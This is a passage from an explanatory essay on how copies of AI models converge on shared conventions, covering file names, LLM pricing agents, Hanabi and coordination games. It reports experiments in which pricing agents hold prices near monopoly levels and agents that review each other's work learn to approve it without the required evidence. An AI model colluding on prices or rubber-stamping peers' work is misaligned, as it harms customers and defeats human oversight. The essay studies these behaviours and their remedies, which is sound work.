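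They then added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the first pair of opinions, the group stayed where the stubborn agents had pushed it. No copy remembered those agents, but each saw the current list, which still reflected their influence. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could get stuck for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for the OpenAI model. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough.

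These copies answered with little or no reasoning and had nothing at stake, so copies with a job to do might resist more. But an organised minority may not need to be as large as these figures suggest, because a copy responds to the choices it sees. A few agents that post often can look like many, and somebody who can edit the list can invent agents.

In a small group, the copies that act first may settle the convention by chance. In a large group that starts with no record, the convention usually depends on how the model responds to earlier choices as they accumulate, and the developer is unlikely to have chosen those responses. Anyone who fills the record before the copies start work can override both influences. That person may be a deployer who leaves an example file in the folder or a programmer who wrote the first half of a codebase years ago. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding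 agents that keep choosing an inefficient function simply because it is already common in the code.

A record can also carry a convention from one model to the next. If a folder already contains a hundred files called results.csv, copies of a new model may follow that name even if they would otherwise have chosen output.csv. But Llama 3.1's drift from Q to M shows that a unanimous record isn't always enough to preserve a convention, and an old convention may disappear when a deployer upgrades the model, even if no one opposed it.

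## When copies coordinate at others' expense: prices

Nobody is harmed when copies of a model all save their output as results.csv. A price can become a convention in the same way, with a table of past prices as the record, but when the copies work for competing sellers, customers pay higher prices as a result. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

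### One market, many stable prices

Most of the experiments use a market that Calvano and three co-authors built for simpler pricing programs in 2020. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version with four firms. Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make, and all four set their prices at the same moment in every period. Firm i sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

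where pᵢ is its price and the sum runs over all four firms. Economists call this logit demand. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from the others. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing, so customers leave the market if every price rises. The firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

If the firms met only once, they would be in equilibrium with all four charging 1.33, the competitive price. An owner of all four firms would charge 2.05, the monopoly price. The collusion index places the firms' average profit π̄ on a scale between these two outcomes:

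Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where πᴺ is profit per firm at the competitive price and πᴹ is profit per firm at the monopoly price. The table applies these formulas to four prices that the firms might share.

| Price all four charge | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Best profit from cutting alone | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 | none |
| 1.50 | 0.121 | 0.33 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
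| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1 | 0.355 | 0.56 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 | 0.543 | not sustainable |

The last column depends on the firms meeting again. Suppose each firm keeps to the common price until somebody cuts, and then all of them charge 1.33 for ever. A firm that cuts gains for one period and loses in every later one. Let δ be its patience, the value it puts today on a unit of profit in the next period. Cutting doesn't pay if

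δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᶜ) / (πᴰ − πᴺ),

where πᶜ is profit at the common price and πᴰ is the best profit from cutting alone. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove a version of this condition for two sellers. With a patience of 0.95, which they gave most of their sellers, any common price from 1.33 to 2.05 is stable. A price of 3.00 isn't, because the threat of competition can't deter anybody when competition pays more.

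This market has a continuous range of equilibria, whereas the file-name task had a handful. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games shows which prices can last but doesn't predict which one a particular group of sellers will reach. The outcome then depends on the sellers' starting prices and on how each responds when a rival undercuts it. When the sellers are copies of a language model, their training and prompt determine both.

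### A few words in the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, so its exact figures are dated. Two copies each set prices for one firm over 300 periods. With two firms, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each copy read the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself one period earlier. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was also a program.

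The researchers compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. In the first, they warned the copy that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods. Copies with the first prompt earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. Copies with the second averaged a price of 1.69 and a collusion index of about 0.55. The added sentence about lower prices gave the copies no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies whether undercutting sells more, copies with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence seems to have worked by making one strategy more prominent, as a label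 does in a matching game.

Newer models show the same result, though more weakly. The 2026 version of the paper adds a test of GPT-5.2 with the first prompt, run that February. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the collusion index works out at about 0.43. Garra (2026) repeated the comparison of prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The wording therefore decided whether most of these markets were competitive, although both prompts gave the copies the same goal.

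### Fear of price wars

Copies with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether these words affected the price. They rewound the finished runs to an early period, replaced a copy's plans with one sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the other notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

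The copies also followed each other's prices. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was one unit higher in one period, a copy's own price was 0.10 higher in the next, compared with 0.02 higher with the second prompt. This pattern is consistent with mild rewards and punishments, but it is weaker evidence than the rewound runs because it shows only a correlation.

Theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will compete harder, so Fish and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4's concern about price wars by telling it that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. But the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the copies' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the copies consider it more.

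A deployer can also change the price without touching the instructions, by changing what the copies see and how they answer. Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is barely above cost. Most standard learning programs end up at that price. When copies of a language model read the raw list of past prices, including the rival's, and named one price per period, they kept prices high. Other copies read summaries and chose a probability for each price, which a program then used to set prices for the next 25 periods. Those copies moved towards the competitive price. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible, but either would be a reasonable way to build a pricing tool.

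### Four models in eleven markets

In all these experiments, the sellers used the same model. If shared weights kept prices high, prices should be lower in a market with models from several vendors. Lee tested this in September 2026 with the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting. In each market, four firms competed for 200 periods, using a shortened version of the first prompt. Lee tested four copies of each model, every pair of models with two copies of each, and all four models together, running each combination 20 times. The figures below cover the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

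| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
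| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Sellers in the Claude and Gemini markets captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and those in the DeepSeek markets captured 24%. Sellers in the GPT markets captured none. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, until so many customers had left that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. The GPT copies planned only to stay near each other's prices, without calculating profit, so the market followed whichever firm had moved last.

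Mixing models did not reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among markets without GPT, the mixed ones averaged 0.66 and the single-model ones 0.58. Only the market with one of each model looked clearly more competitive, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level.

This is compatible with the matching experiments, where copies of one model agreed far more often than mixed pairs. Those players answered once, without seeing each other's answers. Sellers see every price in every period, so they can converge on a common price even if they didn't start with the same one in mind.

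Which models were in the market mattered more than how varied they were. Gemini copies always opened at 3.00 and Claude copies always opened at 2.50, in 220 cases each. These are default answers, like the ones training gives a model for a random number or a colour, but here the default comes at somebody else's expense. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87, both with a wide spread.

Prices mostly fell from those opening levels. When a rival undercut them during the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude copies lowered their own prices in the next period about half the time, and DeepSeek copies did so 63% of the time. After that, Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices, and the market tended to stay where it was. Gemini's prices were the highest at the start and at the end, so Lee describes it as an anchor. When paired with Gemini, DeepSeek's copies ended up in a market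 with an index of 0.73 instead of 0.24. The evidence for any single pairing is thin, since none of the differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts remains statistically significant after Lee's main correction for multiple comparisons. The findings about opening prices and later inertia rest on far more data.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at the opening price of 3.00, and the copies described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The outcome was bad for all of them, and any copy that cut its price alone to about 1.80 would have earned 16 times as much in that period.

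### Who collects the money

The copies' inertia in later periods fits poorly with the usual theory of collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. After period 30, when another seller newly undercut them, Gemini copies cut their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude copies 18% of the time. A seller that cut its price would usually have kept the extra customers, at least for a while. High prices in these markets seem to have lasted mainly because the copies stopped trying other prices.

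DeepSeek's copies benefited from this. In the markets they shared with Gemini's copies, they charged 1.79 on average while Gemini's charged 1.85, and the six-cent difference was worth 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude when the two were paired, and Claude earned slightly more than Gemini. Gemini therefore earned the least of the three models that could hold a price, though it did the most to raise it. GPT earned less than any of its partners because its price drifted, which left it above theirs just after they had cut and below theirs just after they had raised.

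Fish and colleagues had found something similar within one model. When a GPT-4 copy with the first prompt faced one with the second, the copy with the first prompt charged more and the other earned more. A seller might decide to buy the follower's tool and leave a rival to run the leader's. If every seller did so, no leader would be left to keep prices up, and the all-DeepSeek markets suggest that prices would be much lower.

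### Which differences break collusion

Sellers can differ in more than the model they run. Keppo and colleagues varied how patient the sellers were, what data they had, how many there were and what type of program they used. Their sellers ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each arrangement. They set the sellers' patience through the prompt, which stated how much weight to put on future profit.

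| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two concerned only with immediate profit | 1.47 | 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one of them unable to see the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, and a trained Q-learner that no longer learns | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, and a Q-learner that still learns | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
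| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals or different information, and when one of them was a Q-learner, the simple trial-and-error program from the fund experiment. Replacing one copy with a model less than half the size barely affected collusion, though the two sellers took more than twice as long to settle. That agrees with Lee's result. Two sellers with the same goals and information can keep prices up without having the same weights.

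The effect of blindness to the rival's prices follows from the patience condition. If a rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the cutter risks less, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᶜ) / (πᴰ − πᶜ + ρ(πᶜ − πᴺ)).

For four firms charging the monopoly price, the required patience rises from 0.56 when rivals always notice a price cut to 0.72 when they notice half the time.

Collusion looks less fragile than the paper's title suggests when each group of sellers is compared with its own competitive price. The percentages for three, four and five sellers all use the competitive price for two, but the true competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31. Compared with those prices, three sellers charged 46% more, four charged 23% more, and five, which never settled, still charged about 15% more.

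The researchers also ran a check with GPT-5 mini, five times per arrangement. Two patient copies charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one copy cared only about immediate profit, and to 2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Because both averages were still above the monopoly price, the sellers gained from the lower prices, which brought customers back. The collusion index is only about 0.14 at a common price of 2.31, but about 0.96 at 2.00. A difference between sellers that seems to limit collusion in one model's markets could therefore help another model's copies collude more profitably.

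None of these experiments trained a model to set prices, but the arithmetic for a shared policy suggests what could happen if one vendor supplied every seller in a market. If the vendor adjusted its model to raise its customers' average profit, the change would reach all four firms at once. No firm would lose sales to the others, and the best single price for them all would be 2.05. This is the same prisoner's dilemma between copies, with the vendor in place of the deployer who writes both prompts. The vendor could bring this about without intending collusion or looking at a price, just by keeping the versions of the model whose users earned more.

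Field evidence on simpler software fits the idea that the effect on prices depends on every competitor adopting it. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

### Prompts, penalties and new partners

Telling copies not to collude has had very different effects across experiments. In a check by Keppo and colleagues, a short instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price set by two patient copies of GPT-5 mini from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. At that price, 1.04, a seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction for long. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but some remained above the competitive level.

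*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban. It used a different market, in which two firms choose how much to make of each of two products. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. Three of the six pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. With no rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, the top grade on a scale from 0 to 4.

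They then added an outside program that checked the public results after every round and applied penalties from a published list. A firm that showed signs of dividing the market first got a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and could work its way back. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and the average grade fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence,

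p × S ≥ G,

where p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and G is what a firm gains from colluding in each round. If only one case in ten triggers a penalty, it has to be worth ten rounds of gains. The program also put a notice about each firm's status and the possible penalties into every prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminders instead of the fines. And a grade of 1.8 is still close to what the researchers call moderate collusion.

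In Garra's comparison, subtracting expected damages from a seller's profit also brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level and removed the significant gap between the two prompts. Adding another active seller, which entered at random, had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that, in a simulated metal market where buyers and sellers both post prices, oversight by a regulator made sellers less inclined to collude, while letting them talk to one another made them more inclined to.

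Replacing one colluding copy may not end the collusion, even though the newcomer had no part in forming the convention. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this mainly outside markets, with pairs of agents that checked each other's work and had learned to approve it without the evidence the rules required. Once the habit had formed, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy by wiping its memory. While the reward for approving continued, the habit returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. Using a different model as the newcomer did not prevent the habit from returning.

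Stopping the reward didn't end the habit either. Pairs that Cahyono had told about the change still approved each other's unverified work in 56% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every case, but only once the reward had stopped. The lasting fix was to let the agents send each other the full evidence, which made the rule possible to follow. After that, they almost never approved faulty work.

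Wiping agents' memories may do less to lower prices. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets with GPT-6 Luna, one of them a pricing market with Fish and colleagues' prompts, but neither gave a usable test. Fresh sellers had no competitive default to return to, unlike fresh agents checking each other's work, which followed the rule by default. Cahyono therefore couldn't tell lasting collusion from inertia. If the model tends to open with a high price, a regulator who orders a firm to restart its pricing agent may only get the same high price again.

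### Where the law looks for an agreement

Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. Firms that watch and respond to each other's prices usually haven't made one, even if customers pay as much as they would if the firms had agreed to fix prices. The copies in these experiments set prices separately, sent no messages, and in most cases had instructions that didn't mention their rivals' strategies. A prosecutor with every prompt and log would find several sellers that had each asked for high long-run profits. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning.

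Intent is just as hard to find. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who wants to stay within the law and asks the model whether it would collude. GPT-4 answered that it would not, yet its copies charged near-monopoly prices in their experiment. The model's working notes would not establish intent either, because *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found no clear link between how collusively a model priced and how faithful its stated reasoning was.

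American officials have so far approached the problem partly through a firm's duty to understand its own tools. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This duty makes ignorance a poor excuse, but it doesn't turn two firms' separate decisions to buy the same software into an agreement.

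The other approach is to restrict what the software may learn. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, appeared in the Federal Register in 2026. According to Keppo and colleagues, it targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. Their experiment gives this approach some support, since prices fell when one seller couldn't see the other's history. But the copies in that experiment and in Lee's needed only their rivals' past prices and their own results. Landlords may keep their rents private, but shops have to show customers their prices, so a rival's software can read them too.

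A court would find it difficult to assign blame even if the offence were defined more broadly. In Lee's mixed markets, the firm that led prices up was often a Gemini user that earned less than its rivals, while the firm that gained most was a DeepSeek user whose software had mainly undercut the others. The developer whose training produced an opening price of 3.00 sold nothing in the market.

A rule based on outcomes would avoid these puzzles, but it would need a benchmark, and a poorly chosen one can easily mislead. Judged by profits alone, for example, the GPT markets looked more competitive than any other single-model markets, but their customers paid the highest average price in the experiment.

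## How a deployer can set the equilibrium in advance

Before launching several copies, a deployer has to decide which of their separate choices must match and which must differ. Many jobs need both, as when copies save files in one format but run on different servers. It also matters who is harmed if the copies settle on the wrong outcome. If the copies use two file formats, the deployer loses its own work. If they crowd a road or keep a price high, other drivers or customers are harmed, and the deployer may never notice.

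One line in the instructions can settle a file name. That isn't enough when the copies will meet situations that nobody listed in advance.

### Conventions in plain language

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether written conventions can cover such situations, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to lay out each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point per card. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, each of which names a colour or number and points to every matching card in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

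Hints are more useful if the players agree on what they imply. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that one community of players publishes and teaches a system of such agreements. At the system's first level, a hint normally means that the partner should play a card. But if it touches the partner's oldest unhinted card, which they would discard next, it can mean that the card is worth keeping.

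Chirra and colleagues gave each model a coding tool, the rules, a simulator and two hours. The model wrote a program that chose moves from what one player had seen, ran it with itself, and revised it based on the scores, logging the reason for each change. It couldn't test the program with anyone else's. But the researchers told the model that the program would play with independently written partners, and that it should keep the version it thought would do best with them, even if another scored higher with itself. The finished program then played without further input from the model.

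In some runs the model also received the first level of the community's conventions, with worked examples. The table shows average scores out of 25 over six runs. The unfamiliar partner is a bot that follows these conventions and scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Model that wrote the program | With the bot, no conventions | With the bot, conventions | With itself, no conventions | With itself, conventions |
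|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 20.55 | 21.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 19.69 | 21.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 21.93 | 18.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 20.00 | 20.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.02 | 12.79 | 16.80 | 11.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.13 | 10.05 | 16.76 | 11.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.80 | 1.28 | 13.82 | 1.54 |

The conventions brought the four strongest models to within three points of the bot's score. They made the three weakest models' programs much worse at playing with copies of themselves, probably because a half-understood convention leads to wrong plays. Four models were also better at describing the conventions than applying them. Working from memory, they earned 83% to 89% of the marks for description but solved only 42% to 75% of the worked examples.

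The benefit also depended on the partner. When paired with bots trained on records of human games, Fable's programs scored lower with the conventions (18.17) than without them (19.34).

Written conventions can give agents moves that they rarely discover through play. Fukushima and Puphal compared human games with those of agents trained without any text. The humans' advantage came mostly from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. The finesse is a three-player move of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's programs completed no finesses without the written conventions, but completed 32% of the available ones with them.

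Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network to score well with itself while penalising it for departing from the moves of a bot that followed the conventions. The network scored about 22 with the bot, more than the bot scores with itself, and over 24 with its own copy. A deployer who can train a model can therefore choose the equilibrium with a written convention and use training to make the model play well.

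### Reasoning towards the same convention

A deployer can't write instructions for agents that belong to somebody else, so it can only ask its own copies to work out what an independent partner would do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game early and take a point or less. If both take the light to mean a cat, they gain 10, but if they read it in opposite ways, they lose 10. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5, so using the light is better only if Bob has more than a 75% chance of reading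 it as Alice intends.

Hayler and colleagues told five models that their programs would play with independently written ones, possibly by other models. Each model wrote programs covering both roles:

| Model | Both roles from one program | Roles from separate runs of the model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
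| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Nearly every program was consistent with itself, but that isn't enough to predict which of two equally good codes its partner will use. Some programs put the animals in alphabetical order and paired "cat" with "on". Others treated the light as a binary digit, so that "off" was 0 and 0 meant the first animal, the cat. Even two programs that both use alphabetical order can choose different codes if one reads the game in English and the other in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The middle column covers only three pairs of programs per model, but for Claude and DeepSeek it shows that sharing a model didn't guarantee a shared code.

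Telling a copy about its partner made this worse. When models played the game directly instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that Bob was an identical copy. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

Another game removed the common labels. Two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and score a point each time they pull the same one. Each sees the levers under its own fixed, random numbering, so if both pull "lever 1", they pull the same lever only one time in five. If both guess at random until they match and then repeat that choice, they average 6.4 points. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies averaged 7.2 and pairs of Grok copies 6.1, and only 2% of games had no match. Because the game has repeated rounds, the copies could use a lucky match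 as a precedent, which they couldn't do in Cat & Dog.

Programs for the lever game were more erratic. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 points when one program supplied both players and 9.2 when the players came from separate runs. If players can see each other's pulls, the expected score is 9.2 when one keeps its lever and the other copies it, and 2 when both keep their levers or both copy. This looks like the same symmetry problem as in the server task, though the 9.2 average also comes from three pairs.

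Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short set of principles, which ruled out any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. In all 16 pairings of four models, Alice now removed the wall and the pair scored 5 points. But the principles made agents too cautious in a ten-round version where players could learn a code from experience. Copies of Grok averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the principles and 50 with them, because they gave up points for certainty every round.

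Newer models can do better without such principles if they have time to test their programs. Chirra and colleagues also used cooking games in which one player knows the recipe and the other must infer it. On one layout, the best earlier training method averaged 23 points when players came from separate runs, while Fable's programs averaged 218. One program for a similar layout changed its signal if the partner left the pot empty for 20 steps. Fable had written imitation partners with different habits, including slow ones, to check that the program wouldn't change signals needlessly.

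The wording of the goal also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise the score a program gets when paired with itself, stronger models raised that score but lost more when the partner changed. A deployer who tests its copies only with each other could reward the same mistake.

### A rule that leaves one equilibrium

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that teams of language models are unstable largely because nothing in the system selects a convention. One agent may divide a problem into parts while another expects to debate complete answers, and each approach works only if the rest of the team uses it too. If a team settles on the worse of two conventions a fixed share of the time, its total losses grow in proportion to the number of tasks, however much the agents talk.

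Their method gives each agent a bonus for varied choices, equal to α times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the options. The agent then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

e^(Q(a)/α),

where Q(a) is the payoff it expects from a. Without the bonus, a tiny change in the others' behaviour can flip an agent's best reply. With it, the reply changes gradually. Xie and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium remains if α is larger than a number L, which measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another. Under further smoothness conditions, training converges on that equilibrium.

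The theory assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and agents that share information only through a public record. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on α may be stricter than necessary for language models, and they treat it mainly as a guide to design.

One version of DICE leaves the models unchanged and learns which prompt settings to give them, while the other fine-tunes the models. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the first scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than other prompt-based methods, and the second scored 8.5 points higher than other fine-tuning methods. Those tasks have better and worse answers, so the results don't show that DICE could settle an arbitrary choice.

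The file-name task shows why it might not. If the partner writes results.csv with probability p, writing results.csv has an expected payoff of p and writing output.csv has one of 1 − p. With α at 0.3, the formula gives three equilibria, in which both copies write results.csv 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. With α above 0.5, only the 50% equilibrium remains, and the copies fail to match half the time. The payoffs don't distinguish the names, so a rule that gives a single answer has to give both names the same probability. A small bonus for one name would help, but a deployer who has picked a name could just write it in the prompt.

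### The methods side by side

| Method | Situation it suits | Situation it harms | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default from training | Matching on familiar choices | Differing, or a change of model | Developer |
| Culture prompt | Matching where local habits suggest an answer | Differing, or matching people with other habits | Deployer |
| Written convention | Many related choices, with a capable model | Weak models, or partners that don't follow it | Deployer, or whoever writes a common rulebook |
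| Shared principles for meeting strangers | One-off meetings where a mismatch is costly | Repeated play, where agents could learn a code | Developers and deployers who adopt them |
| Roles or numbers, with a rule | Differing, or matching and differing in turn | Copies started without a label, or with a duplicate | Deployer |
| Private random numbers or dice | Differing without roles | Matching, if copies use them there too | Deployer |
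| Mixed models | Fewer collisions on open-ended choices | Matching on open-ended choices | Deployer |
| Public message | Matching | Differing, if all readers react alike | Author of the message |
| Private recommendations | Differing, or conflicting interests | Anyone the coordinator disfavours | Coordinator |
| Record of earlier choices | Repeated matching | Replacing a poor convention | Whoever fills the record |
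| DICE | Teams that train together on tasks with better and worse answers | Choices between equally good options | Deployer able to run the training |
| Penalties for collusion | Competing sellers | Cases where detection is rare or the benchmark is wrong | Marketplace or regulator |

### Twenty copies, six servers and one file format

Suppose 20 copies process data for one deployer. They share six servers that can each run four jobs at once. Another program will read all the results, so the copies must save them in the same format.

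If the model chooses CSV 90% of the time by default, all 20 copies in a batch will choose it only 12% of the time. An instruction to use CSV prevents most mismatches, but even if each copy follows it 99% of the time, the whole batch is correct only 82% of the time. The deployer should therefore also have its software reject other formats and ask the copy to save the file again.

The six servers can take 24 jobs in total, but if each of the 20 copies picks a server for its job at random, all six stay within their limits only about 7% of the time. A habit of choosing the first server on the list would make overloads more likely. The deployer can number the copies from 1 to 20 and have them take the servers in rotation. Copies 1, 7, 13 and 19 use server 1, copies 2, 8, 14 and 20 use server 2, and so on, so two servers get four jobs and the other four get three. The copies can ignore their numbers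 when they choose a format.

The rotation also has to work when a server fails. If server 6 goes down, the other five have exactly 20 places, and a rotation through five servers fills them, but all the copies have to switch to it together. If only the even-numbered copies have the new list of servers, server 1 gets six jobs and servers 3 and 5 get five each, while servers 2 and 4 get only two each. The deployer can avoid this by changing the list only between batches, so that every copy in a batch reads the same version. Any copy that still finds its server full can wait for a time set by its own random number before trying again.

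If a deployer can run a central scheduler, it should probably have the scheduler assign each copy a server, so that no copy has to apply a rule. The rotation is more useful when copies start in different places or can't reach the scheduler.

### What one deployer can't settle

The rotation works because one deployer numbers every copy. Suppose a second company starts two copies on the same servers and numbers them 1 and 2 under the same rule. They go to servers 1 and 2, which are full, even though the other four each have a free place. Both companies' instructions were sensible, but neither can see the other's copies.

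A developer can also change how copies respond to the same instructions by releasing a new model. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 usually removed the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6% to 11% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. A deployer who relied on the older model's caution would have lost it by upgrading. Software that rejects the wrong format or assigns a server keeps working after a model update, so it is safer than a convention that depends on how the model interprets it.

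A deployer could also use any of these methods to set prices. If a few pages of plain language can make separately written Hanabi programs compatible, a pricing guide might help rival sellers coordinate on higher prices. A deployer that profits from those prices would have little reason to correct them.

### Who should have the authority to choose

One argument for leaving selection to a platform, such as a cloud provider or a marketplace, is that it can see more than any one company can. The provider in the server example could number both companies' copies in one sequence or assign them places directly, which neither company could do alone. A marketplace sees every seller's prices. A regulator can act for customers, who have no say in anyone's prompt. Outside penalties also reduced collusion in simulated markets where a written ban had not.

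Central control also has risks. A mistake in a message sent to every copy reaches all of them, as happened with the traffic warning. A platform also has its own interests. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices rise. If it recommended prices to competing sellers, they could collude through it.

Regulators have less of a stake in the outcome, but they would struggle to keep up, because a rule written for one model's habits may be out of date after the next release. Banning a particular signal may not work either. Fukushima and Puphal stopped trained Hanabi agents from using one convention at a time, and this lowered scores little more than blocking equally common plays at random, partly because the meaning reappeared in other situations. Blocking several conventions together lowered scores by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each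 one separately added up to 0.77. Sellers may be less able than Hanabi agents to replace a banned signal, but a regulator shouldn't assume so.

Authority should probably depend on who would bear the loss from a bad choice. A deployer can choose its own file format because the loss would be its own. The operator of a shared server or road is better placed to allocate space on it, if users can see and challenge the rule. For prices, a regulator could set limits on outcomes and let sellers compete within them, so that no official has to choose the price.

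This leaves out the developer, who may change a default in an update without knowing anybody relied on it. At a minimum, a developer could give notice of updates and keep the old version available long enough for deployers to compare the two.

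## How to audit which equilibrium copies will reach

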